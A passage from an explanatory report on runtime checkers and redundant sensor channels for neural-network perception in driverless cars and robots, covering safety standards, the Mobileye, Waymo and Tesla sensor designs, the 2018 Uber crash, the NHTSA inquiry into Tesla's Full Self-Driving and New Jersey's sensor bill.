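If the 7,565 obstacles were independent, finding no misses among them would put the miss rate below about one in 2,500 with 95% confidence. Many are the same objects in successive frames, so the true limit is weaker. The researchers also judged the doubtful cases themselves and left out bad weather, where the lidar's conditions don't hold. The result is consistent with the proof, but it is far from enough on its own to support a rate such as one miss in a million.

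Bansal and colleagues then connected the checker to Apollo, an open-source driving system, in a simulator. From the guaranteed detection range they calculated a maximum safe speed:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL,

which is the stopping-distance formula solved for v. For the back of a saloon car, 0.75 m high, the limit was 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. The simulated lidar had a range of 100 m, but this speed corresponds to a stopping distance of only 21 m, because its beams were too widely spaced to guarantee detection farther away.

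In 2,400 simulations, the car with the checker approached a stationary vehicle at different speeds and from different distances. In a third of the runs, the vehicle was deleted from the main channel's output. Below the speed limit, the outcomes matched those of an ideal car that braked as hard as it could from the start, though both crashed when they started too close to stop. Above the limit, the car with the checker crashed more often than the ideal car.

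The limit assumes a delay of 10 milliseconds, but the checker's own software took up to 48 milliseconds in their measurements. Adding that and a wait of up to 100 milliseconds for the next scan lowers the limit to about 16.7 m/s. Weather reduces it much more. As a rule of thumb, Bansal and colleagues expect a lidar's range to fall to a tenth of its normal value in haze and a hundredth in dense fog. In haze, the simulated lidar would reach 10 m, giving a limit of about 12 m/s. In dense fog it would reach 1 m, which is less than the distance to its first ground point, so the guarantee would no longer hold and the car would have to stop.

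The checker also brakes when it doesn't need to. In one run with the obstacle in the next lane, the car braked more with the checker than without it. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce unnecessary braking by giving the checker the main network's estimate of where the lanes are. The checker then brakes for unreported obstacles in the car's own lane, eases off the accelerator for those in neighbouring lanes, and ignores the rest.

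This breaks the usual rule that a checker must not use learned outputs, so they work out when it is allowed. The checker may use an output if errors can't pass between it and the main obstacle detector in either direction. It may not use anything that feeds the obstacle detector, such as a shared early processing stage, because one error there could disable both the detector and the checker. They allow lane detection as a source and assume that it works correctly, much as the design of a brake controller assumes working brakes.

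The argument covers errors that pass from one program to another, but lane and obstacle detection can also fail together because they use the same images. Low sun on a wet road may hide both a lane marking and a stopped car. A checker that uses the detected lanes might then place the stopped car in the wrong lane and ignore it. For example, a lane error alone might lead to a crash 20% of the time, a missed obstacle might do so 90% of the time, and a lane error might mislead the checker half the time. If both errors occur, the paper's formula then gives a crash probability of 92% without a checker, 20% with one that ignores lanes, and 56% with one that uses them. The paper states that its guarantee excludes this case. It also assumes stationary obstacles and working sensors, but the main network and the checker both use lidar, so a dirty lidar could affect both channels.

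The separation also has to extend to the computer. Nesti and colleagues built a small rover with a camera and a lidar and divided its processor into two isolated parts. Neural networks run in one part under Linux, while sensing, monitoring and the fallback controller run in the other. If a network crashes or responds late, the other part can take over. The monitor limits the rover's speed and how close it gets to obstacles. Both parts share one chip, so a fault in the chip or its power supply could stop them together.

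*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) shows that a safety guarantee holds only when its assumptions do. Its method corrects learned perception using a model, built from data, of the true situations that could have produced each perception output. In 54 simulated driving scenarios, the car was safe every time with perfect perception but only nine times with learned perception. The correction kept those nine safe and made 33 of the other 45 safe. In the remaining 12, the true situation was outside the range the model allowed for, so the proof of safety did not apply.

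### Monitors that learn

A checker can also be a neural network that predicts when the main channel will fail. In *IVOA*, Rabiee and Biswas (2019) trained one for a robot that avoids obstacles with stereo cameras. The stereo software was classical, so in this case the learned network checks a geometric method.

A Kinect depth camera mounted on the robot provided the reference for training. For each spot on the floor ahead, the software compared the stereo result with the Kinect's and labelled the matching patch of the image. If stereo found the spot clear but the Kinect found an obstacle, the label was "miss", and in the reverse case it was "ghost". Two further labels marked the spots where the two sensors agreed. The network learned to predict the label from the patch alone, so other robots could use it without a depth camera.

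The robot covered more than 1.4 km indoors and outdoors and produced about six million patches. On separate test runs, the network's average accuracy across the four labels was about 90%. The system ran each patch through the network 20 times with random parts of the network switched off, and treated patches whose results varied as uncertain. Discarding the least certain 30% raised accuracy above 96%. The robot still has to do something about the discarded patches, and slowing down for nearly a third of all patches would delay it considerably.

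The network also showed its developers where stereo failed. The main causes were reflections on the floor, which looked like holes, and dark strips at the foot of walls. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) uses such predictions to choose routes and reports significantly fewer navigation failures.

Like other networks that learn from a sensor, this one also learns the sensor's mistakes. It can warn of errors that the Kinect would have caught, but not of a glass door that both the Kinect and the stereo cameras miss. Rabiee and Biswas also had to avoid strong sunlight when they collected training data outdoors.

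Monitors that use only the main network's internal activity have produced weaker results. The best version of *TRIM* had an AUROC of 0.704, where 0.5 is guessing. The test set had 6,019 frames, and in 918 of them the detector had missed at least one object in a corridor ahead of the car. To catch 95% of those frames, the monitor had to raise false alarms on 75.9% of the others. At that setting, about 18% of its alarms were real, compared with 15% if it had picked frames at random. The paper therefore describes it as a supporting signal that takes little compute, not as a safety mechanism.

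*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) evaluates a monitor by its safety gain (the danger it removes) and its residual hazard (the danger that remains). It adds that a good monitor should not make the machine less available. By that standard, a monitor that raises an alarm on three quarters of good frames is useless for stopping a car, though it might help engineers choose which recordings to inspect.

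### What geometry cannot check

A geometric checker can establish that something is there, how far away it is and how fast it is moving, but not what it means. A lidar can measure the housing of a traffic light to within centimetres without detecting which lamp is lit. If the main channel mistakes red for green, the checker detects no conflict until another car enters the path. At 15 m/s, the example car needs 2.3 seconds to stop, and a crossing car at the same speed covers about 35 m in that time. The checker would therefore have to react while the crossing car is still that far down the side road and might be about to stop.

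A person's intention raises the same difficulty. A pedestrian standing 1.5 m from the car's path could walk into it at 1.4 m/s in about 1.1 seconds, before the car can stop. A checker that allows for every possible movement would brake for almost everyone on the pavement. Assuming that people will stay where they are avoids this, but it is a guess about their intentions, and a wrong guess can be fatal. Designers can reduce the problem by making the car drive more slowly near people, but they can't remove it by measuring distance.

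Even judging whether an object is solid takes some interpretation. A lidar detects whatever reflects its light, so a plastic bag and a rock of the same size can produce similar points. A robot near a staircase needs a different check, because the danger there is the absence of a floor.

At the workbench, the person might raise a flat palm to mean "stop" or "five more parts". The depth map may be identical in both cases, so a depth sensor can't be used to check whether the gesture network output the right meaning. It can confirm that a hand was present where the network reported one, which catches commands read from a shadow or a poster. It can also keep the arm still while anything is in the arm's path. If the network mistakes "stop" for "continue", the arm may ruin a part, but it should not hit the person's hand.

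The geometric checker can't prevent harm that doesn't involve a collision. Suppose a person signals "stop" because a part has come loose inside the machine, and the network misreads the signal. The checker will let the arm continue because its path is clear. Catching that error requires a second channel that can interpret the signal, and that channel would almost certainly be a neural network too. Its designers couldn't plausibly assume it was perfect, so they would again have to find out how often both networks misread the same signal.

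## Separate sensor channels in robots and driverless cars

Companies already sell sensors that keep a robot arm still while anything is in its path. Factories have long used light curtains and laser scanners to stop machines when a person comes close, and some now use depth cameras. Carmakers agree much less about how to arrange their sensors. Mobileye, Waymo and Tesla have each chosen a different design, and regulators and legislators have begun to question the choice of design.

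### Depth cameras that stop machines

A consumer depth camera may measure distance as accurately as a safety-rated one, but the two handle faults differently. If a consumer camera's projector weakens or its lens gets dirty, it usually keeps sending depth maps, with more holes or larger errors. A safety-rated camera tests itself while it runs and stops the machine when it finds a fault. Its maker also states the smallest object it can detect, the range at which it can do so, and its maximum response time.

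*Safety of machinery* (IEC TS 61496-4-3, 2022), a specification from the International Electrotechnical Commission, sets the requirements for stereo cameras. It applies to devices that use two or more cameras, with or without a projected pattern, to detect people or parts of people in a fixed volume called the detection zone. The device must respond whenever a standard test piece is anywhere in that zone, whether moving or still.

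Many of the tests target weaknesses of stereo matching. Testers use black, grey, white and retro-reflective test pieces, low contrast, and backgrounds with repeating patterns like the workbench's rows of holes. They also shine light at the device and run a second device of the same design nearby to check whether the two projected patterns interfere. An annex gives calculations of how a rounded body appears in an image when its colour matches the background, as with a grey glove on a grey bench.

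The specification treats the region just in front of the cameras separately because the device can't detect objects reliably there. If a cable comes loose and hangs in front of one lens, the device must detect any resulting loss of performance in the detection zone and go into lock-out, a state that prevents normal operation. A consumer camera might treat the same cable as a nearby object and leave a gap in the depth map behind it.

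Because the depth readings contain random error, the software has to trigger slightly beyond the edge of the zone. The arm at the workbench has to stop for anything less than 1.00 m from the cameras, and each reading has a standard deviation of 2 cm. If the software triggers at exactly 1.00 m, it will detect a hand at that distance only half the time. To detect it 99.9% of the time, the software has to trigger at about 1.06 m. The extra 6 cm is part of the specification's tolerance zone, where the device detects the test piece less often than it must inside the detection zone.

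The specification assumes that the spacing, direction and focal length of the cameras never change, and it does not cover moving devices. Outdoor use, changing backgrounds and cameras that look horizontally may need extra tests. It also leaves out complex classification of the detected object, so a device that meets it determines only whether something is in the zone, as the geometric checkers do. Its introduction recommends independent expert review, and the working group considered these devices unsuitable for safety unless someone could establish a high level of confidence in them.

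The German company Pilz introduced one such product, SafetyEYE, in 2006. It watches a work area from above with three cameras. Another German company, SICK, sells a safety-rated time-of-flight camera called safeVisionary2. Such products carry a performance level from ISO 13849, the general standard for machine control systems. SafetyEYE reaches level d, which allows between one dangerous failure in a million hours and one in ten million. SafeVisionary2 reaches level c, which allows up to three in a million hours.

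These figures cover equipment failures, such as a broken circuit, but not cases where working equipment measures the wrong distance. A level d camera may still miss more than one hand in a million if the hands are hard to detect, so the tests with dark and low-contrast objects matter as much to a buyer as the performance level.

ISO 13849 uses a checklist to address common-cause failures. A two-channel design needs at least 65 out of 100 points, awarded for measures such as physical separation and protection against contamination and electrical interference. Diversity, such as using different technologies in the two channels, is worth 20 points. Two identical channels can therefore pass without any points for diversity, even though both might fail to detect the same black glove.

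### Robots that share space with people

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots, with one part for the robot and another for the complete installation. The 2011 edition generally required performance level d and a structure in which no single fault disables a safety function. The 2025 edition is more explicit about individual safety functions and includes the rules for people working close to robots, which ISO had published separately as ISO/TS 15066.

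One of those rules covers robots that slow down or stop as a person approaches. The distance between them has to stay above

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z.

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the time the system takes to react, T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop, and B is the distance it covers while stopping. C is how far a hand or arm can reach into the zone before the sensor detects it, and Z is the uncertainty in both positions.

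For a person walking at 1.6 m/s and a robot moving at 1 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping time of 0.3 seconds, the first two terms are 0.64 m and 0.10 m. If B is 0.15 m, C is 0.13 m and Z is 0.05 m, S is 1.07 m. The depth camera's measurement error is only a small part of this distance. But if an ordinary computer pauses for half a second before it processes a depth map, the person and the robot come 1.3 m closer, which is more than the whole safety distance. A safety-rated camera therefore needs a guaranteed response time as well as good accuracy.

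Mobile robots need different rules because the background changes as they move. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, which commonly detect people with safety-rated laser scanners mounted near the floor. Such a scanner measures distances in a single horizontal plane, so it can detect a person's ankles but miss a table top or a protruding load above that plane. A depth camera can cover the space above the plane. Because the two sensors mostly cover different spaces, the camera may not be able to replace a failed scanner.

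The workbench rule, to stop whenever the channels disagree, is harder to apply to humanoid robots because stopping can itself be dangerous. When a fixed arm loses power, its brakes hold it in place, but a robot that balances on two legs falls over, and one that is 1.7 m tall can hit anyone within about 1.7 m. A humanoid would have to crouch or sit down before stopping, and its balance control would have to keep working while it did. In 2025, ISO began work on ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that need active control to stay upright. Until it is complete, manufacturers have to build their safety case from standards for other machines.

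European law gives designers a further reason to keep the checking channel simple. The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It is debatable whether this requirement covers a network that stops changing after training, but it clearly doesn't cover a rule based on measured height above the bench.

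### Mobileye's two models of the road

Among carmakers and their suppliers, Mobileye has the design closest to the separate channels described so far. According to *True Redundancy*, Mobileye's page about the design, the company has built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another on radar and lidar alone. Each channel has to detect everything that matters and build its own model of the surroundings. The production car combines the two channels. Mobileye calls the cameras the "backbone" and adds radar and lidar to lengthen the time between failures.

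Mobileye gives two reasons for keeping sensor channels separate. The company argues that if a car merges its sensor data before building a model of its surroundings, every software update requires hundreds of millions of hours of test data, whereas two separate channels need only tens of thousands of hours each. This saving assumes that the channels fail almost independently, which itself takes a lot of work to prove. Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, also says that a car with separate channels can keep driving when one fails, while a car with a single merged model has to stop.

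The second argument works well when the failure is obvious, such as when a camera stops sending pictures. It is weaker when both channels appear to be working but give conflicting readings, because the car then has to select which one to use.

In 2024 Mobileye published a scheme for this, called Primary, Guardian and Fallback. The primary system produces an answer, such as where the lane runs. The guardian checks only whether that answer is acceptable, and if it isn't, the car uses the fallback system's answer. The car goes wrong only if at least two of the three systems fail together. If the primary is right, the guardian must reject its answer by mistake and the fallback must also be wrong. If the primary is wrong, either the guardian must accept its answer or the fallback must fail too. Unlike a majority vote, the scheme can handle answers that are never exactly equal, such as three slightly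 different lane positions, but it is just as vulnerable to correlated failure.

The radar-lidar model adds little protection against errors in some tasks, such as reading traffic lights. Separating the channels also suits Mobileye's business. The company sells its camera channel in SuperVision, a driver-assistance product, so it can earn money from half of the driverless system before the whole is ready.

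### Waymo's merged view and its check on plans

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, combines lidar, cameras and radar. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a Waymo blog post by Srikanth Thirumalai, describes what each contributes. Lidar measures the shape of the surroundings. Cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights. Radar tracks speed and keeps working in heavy rain, fog or dust that obscures the cameras. Waymo treats its detailed maps as another input, which helps when visibility is poor.

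The post calls the combined view redundant and the sensors complementary. Both can be true of the hardware, but once the car has merged the data into one view, its other software can't compare separate results from each sensor. A clear lidar reading may reveal a pedestrian whom the camera data alone would have missed. But a network could also learn to give the lidar reading too little weight, for instance because the training data contained many false reflections.

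Waymo cites its driving record as evidence that cameras aren't enough. The record can't establish this by itself, because the cars had all three kinds of sensor and nobody knows how they would have driven with only one. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) gives a more direct comparison, reporting that when Waymo trained its models, visibility was far better with all three kinds of sensor than with one or more removed. This is useful evidence that the extra sensors give the car better information, but it doesn't measure how many crashes they prevent, or how well a company could do if it put all its effort into cameras. Waymo also has a commercial reason to argue for more sensors, since its main rival uses only cameras.

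The post also describes a separate onboard AI system that checks every trajectory, or planned path, proposed by the main driving system against traffic laws and physical limits. It intervenes if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. The system uses ideas from reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, and from generative AI. Waymo considers this system essential because when a single network turns images directly into steering commands, engineers can't easily work out why it made a particular decision.

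The validation layer can reject a path that runs through the position of a cyclist the main system has detected. If perception has missed the cyclist, the path may be lawful, smooth and well clear of every known obstacle, and a layer that relies on the same list of obstacles will approve it. To catch the error, the layer needs its own evidence that something is there, such as raw lidar distances. Waymo's description covers the rules that the layer enforces, but not where it gets its information about the road.

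Part of the layer is also learned, so its designers can't claim that it is probably perfect, though they might claim this of a very simple checker.

Waymo has another AI system, the Critic, that looks for poor driving in recordings and simulations. It helps engineers find weaknesses, but it reviews driving afterward, so it can't stop a car that is about to hit someone.

### The case for cameras alone

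Tesla relies entirely on cameras. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* reports that the company announced in May 2021 that it would remove radar from the Model 3 and Model Y cars it built in the United States. According to Contrary Research, an investor's research arm, a Tesla uses eight cameras, while Waymo's fifth-generation car has 29 cameras, six radars and five lidars. Waymo's next generation has 13 cameras, six radars and four lidars.

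Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and neural networks should be able to drive too. Human driving is good evidence that visible light usually carries enough information. Some of the detector tests on nuScenes also support this, since newer networks found pedestrians that older ones had missed in the same images. If many of a camera channel's misses come from its network, better training may remove them at no extra cost per car.

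Cost is the strongest practical argument for camera-only cars. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* points out that serving the American ride-hailing market will eventually require millions of vehicles, and that cameras are cheaper than lidar. If a camera-only car is safer than an average driver, selling it cheaply to many people could prevent more deaths than selling a still safer car to a few. Suppose an expensive design prevents 80% of the deaths human drivers would have caused and replaces 5% of driving. A cheaper design that prevents 50% but replaces 20% of driving would save two and a half times as many lives. The argument fails if the cheaper car is no safer than the drivers it replaces.

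Musk also claimed in August 2025 that lidar and radar make cars less safe because of "sensor contention", asking, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" (Electrek, 2025). He said Tesla had turned off its radars to increase safety.

A car on a motorway can't safely stop every time its sensors disagree. If the radar reports too many objects that aren't there, engineers may make the car ignore most of its warnings, and the radar then helps very little. Using only one kind of sensor also avoids the calibration and timing faults that arise between different kinds.

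But removing the radar ends the disagreement between the sensors without correcting the camera's errors. If the camera misses a stationary lorry, the car has lost one way of detecting the mistake. Designers also have options between fully relying on the radar and ignoring it, such as having the car ease off the accelerator until more readings arrive. Musk's argument is therefore strong against a poor second sensor with poor rules for using it, but much weaker against a good one.

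The comparison with human eyes is also limited because people crash in fog and low sun, and a driverless car has to do better than that to be worth having. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov argues, in a talk reported in Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*, that "weak sensing" has a safety ceiling well below superhuman performance. No network can recover a pedestrian from pixels that the sun has saturated. Whether the ceiling is too low depends on how often such scenes occur and whether the car slows down in time, and neither company's argument settles that question.

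The table compares the designs. Tesla's entry for a missed person assumes a car with a supervising driver.

| | Mobileye | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras; radar and lidar | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras |
| Models of the road | Two, one for each channel | One merged view | One, from cameras |
| If camera data alone would miss a person | The radar-lidar model may contain the person | Lidar or radar data may put the person into the merged view | The driver may notice |
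| Commercial interest | Sells the camera channel separately | Has already invested in all three kinds of sensor | Has sold millions of cars without lidar |

### What the car standards ask

Two international standards address how these designs can fail. One of them, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic parts. It grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. A designer can split a grade D requirement between two redundant parts and develop each to grade B, but only after showing that the parts are sufficiently independent.

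To show this, engineers analyse two kinds of dependent failure. In a cascading failure, a fault in one part makes another fail, as when a short circuit in a lidar lowers the camera's supply voltage. In a common cause failure, a single event disables both directly, as when water enters both housings. They look for shared power supplies, clocks, software, suppliers and locations, and either remove each connection or explain why it is acceptable. The result is mainly an argument, because the standard sets no maximum value for the error correlation ρ.

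ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without any malfunction. For example, a camera blinded by low sun may be working as designed, and so may a network that has never learned to recognise an overturned lorry. The standard calls circumstances that expose such weaknesses "triggering conditions". Developers have to look for these conditions, reduce the danger and show that the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from conditions they haven't discovered.

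A car with two channels needs to be analysed under both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Fog can make a camera and a lidar miss the same pedestrian, although neither has a fault in the sense of ISO 26262. Engineers who checked only the wiring and computers might therefore accept the channels as independent. ISO 21448 treats fog as a triggering condition, and engineers need to estimate how often it makes both channels miss an object at once. That estimate requires the same demanding tests that Gottschalk, Berk and their colleagues analysed.

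### The person whom the sensors detected

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The crash was one of the four fatal crashes that led Bansal and colleagues to design their checker. The car, a modified Volvo, carried cameras, radar and lidar. According to the 2019 report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, the radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and the lidar 5.2 seconds before.

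The car was then about 110 m away, traveling at about 44 miles an hour. With the delay and braking used in the earlier examples, it would have needed about 32 m to stop. The sensors had detected Herzberg in time for the car to stop, but the software failed to predict that she would cross its path.

The system classified Herzberg first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a vehicle again, and later as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it had no useful record of her steady movement across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would usually follow their lanes. The designers had also made no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

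The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed its response for one second. Uber had added this delay because the system produced false alarms, and the company relied on the person in the driver's seat to act in the meantime. The car covered more than 18 m during the delay. By then the system could no longer avoid the collision. It sounded a warning and began to slow gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

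A geometric checker might have helped, even without classifying anything. Herzberg was partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 28 m away. If a checker had begun an emergency stop then, the car would have slowed to roughly 17 miles an hour by impact. A checker that also used Herzberg's steady sideways movement could have stopped the car completely.

The Volvo already had a checker of sorts in its factory-fitted emergency braking, which worked separately from Uber's system, but Uber had disabled it whenever the computer was driving. Uber told the NTSB it did this because the Volvo's radar and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could interfere, and because the brakes had no rule for deciding between commands from two systems. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its braking active, the car avoided the collision in 17 and hit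 the pedestrian at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the safety driver, who was looking at a phone, and criticised Uber's management of the risk. Its findings show that even useful extra sensors can't prevent a crash if the software discards the record of a detected person's movement, waits for confirmation and overrides the system that would have braked.

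### Cameras in glare and dust

In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), after four reported crashes in poor visibility. FSD steers and brakes the car, but the driver must supervise it. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), dated 18 March, closed the first stage and moved the case to a more detailed engineering analysis. By then investigators had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal.

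NHTSA was examining a defect in Tesla's software, which is meant to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or did not warn the driver until just before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed other crashes in similar conditions, and in each one Full Self-Driving (FSD) had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

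Tesla started work on an update to the detection software in June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash from seven months earlier. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also announced a method called direct photon counting, which it says removes the effect of glare. In March, NHTSA did not yet know which cars had it.

These crashes are especially relevant to a cross-check because the driver is the second channel in a car with FSD. The driver and the cameras both use visible light, so low sun or dust can impair them together. A driver who has watched the system work well for months may also be slow to react, and a warning immediately before a crash leaves no time to respond. Radar keeps working in most glare and dust, so it should be less likely than a camera to fail when the driver does.

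NHTSA's investigation doesn't yet establish that radar would have prevented the crashes. The notice that opened the engineering analysis (NHTSA, 2026) covers about 3.2 million vehicles and concerns the failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver, not the lack of another sensor. A camera-only car that recognised glare in time and slowed down might satisfy NHTSA. An engineering analysis can lead NHTSA to seek a recall, but it is not a ruling that a defect exists.

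NHTSA has nevertheless asked Tesla about its choice of sensors. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on 2 July, covers all material connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. NHTSA also asks how far the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and requests tests in poor visibility from before and after Tesla switched to cameras alone in 2021.

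Tesla's answers could supply the comparison that public data lacks if the older and newer systems went through the same tests. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September to answer eight of the questions in full, including those about the radar document and the earlier tests. Although the radar document's title sounds damaging, it doesn't show what Tesla measured or concluded.

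### New Jersey's sensor bill

The New Jersey Legislature's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate, No. 1677* (2026) would set up a three-year pilot programme for driverless cars. Each car would need a camera system and "two distinct sensing modalities" that can detect and track obstacles if the cameras fail, so that the car can avoid them while coming to a safe stop.

Popa (2026), in *New Jersey's robotaxi bill could ban Tesla over lidar*, explains that the bill would in practice require lidar and radar, so Tesla's driverless taxis could not operate in the state without new hardware. The bill's sponsor, Senator Andrew Zwicker, is a physicist. New York has a nearly identical bill, and New Jersey would be the first state to enact such a requirement.

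In July 2026, Popa described the bill as still moving through the legislature. The Senate Transportation Committee had adopted the current text on 11 May. The Assembly's version went to that chamber's Appropriations Committee on 1 June, according to LegiScan's *NJ S1677* (2026), and FastDemocracy's *A 3968* (2026) lists a hearing there for 23 June.

The bill's requirement resembles the workbench redundancy test, in which the arm must still stop when engineers unplug the camera. It is stricter than a requirement for more sensors, because a car would fail if its merged model stopped working without camera data. But it applies only when the camera system fails, and it may not count as a failure if the camera works but its network misses a pedestrian. The bill also does not require the car to compare the sensors' outputs. A manufacturer could comply with a lidar and radar system that takes over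 only when the cameras stop working.

Tesla opposes the bill and, in *Contact Members of the New Jersey Legislature to Oppose S. 1677*, asks residents to demand technology-neutral rules based on safety outcomes. A hardware rule can become outdated, and this bill would keep a camera-only car off the road even if it proved safer than its rivals. Tesla also says that more than 94% of serious crashes involve human error. That figure doesn't help to choose between designs, because it doesn't measure how many new errors a particular car would make.

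A rule based on outcomes is difficult to use because serious outcomes are rare. The bill requires at least 50,000 miles on New Jersey's public roads with a human in the driver's seat before a car may drive without one. If a car finished those miles without a major incident, its true rate of major incidents could still be as high as about one per 17,000 miles, at 95% confidence. Such a test can rule out a very bad car, but it can't show that one design causes fewer deaths than another. Legislators who want a safeguard before the cars arrive therefore have to rely partly on how the cars work.

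They could do this without naming sensors. For example, the state could require a car to stop for test dummies in glare, fog and dust, and again after an inspector covers its cameras or replaces their live feed with an old picture. A camera-only car would probably fail the last two tests unless it recognised the problem and stopped, which might be acceptable at low speed.

### What crash records can attribute to sensors

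Comparing Tesla's crashes with Waymo's does not settle the argument, because if one fleet crashes less, the reason could be something other than its sensors. Waymo's taxis drive without anyone at the wheel, on roads that the company has mapped in detail. Drivers use Tesla's FSD on many more kinds of road, supervise it and can turn it off when conditions get difficult. A crash that follows a late takeover may count against the system or the driver, depending on who compiles the figures.

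Comparing death rates also requires many miles of driving. US roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. Even if a fleet drove 200 million miles without a death, the upper limit on its death rate at 95% confidence would be about 1.5 per 100 million miles, still above the average. Minor crashes are far more common, so they can reveal a difference sooner, but it may not match the difference in deaths. For example, a car that brakes for objects that aren't there might have more minor rear-end collisions but hit fewer pedestrians.

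The nine crashes in NHTSA's investigation can't be turned into a rate, because nobody has published how many miles FSD drove in glare or dust. NHTSA also believes crashes may have been under-reported, because Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying them consistently. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode. Those figures would help, but they would still combine mileage from clear and foggy days.

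Company statistics need similar care. In a letter to NHTSA on 16 June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and described the analysis behind Tesla's claims about FSD's safety as weak and misleading. The office also criticised gaps in NHTSA's own data. Waymo's records show more clearly what the software did, since no supervising driver intervenes, but the effect of the sensors is still mixed with that of the maps, routes and software.

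The records of a single crash sometimes show more than a comparison of fleets. In Tempe, the logs recorded when each sensor first detected Herzberg, so investigators could rule out a sensing failure and trace the error through the software. If a car has several kinds of sensor, engineers can also replay a crash or near miss without the data from one kind and check whether the others would have detected the danger. They can do the same for thousands of ordinary journeys and count how often one kind of sensor detected something that another missed.

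If a camera-only car misses a lorry in low sun, there is no radar recording to show whether radar would have detected it. Tesla could fit radar or lidar to some of its cars for testing, continue to use only the cameras for driving, and compare the recordings afterwards. New Jersey's bill would require cars to keep their sensor inputs from the 30 seconds before a collision. If a car had several kinds of sensor, investigators could then check which of them had detected the obstacle and whether the software had used the information.
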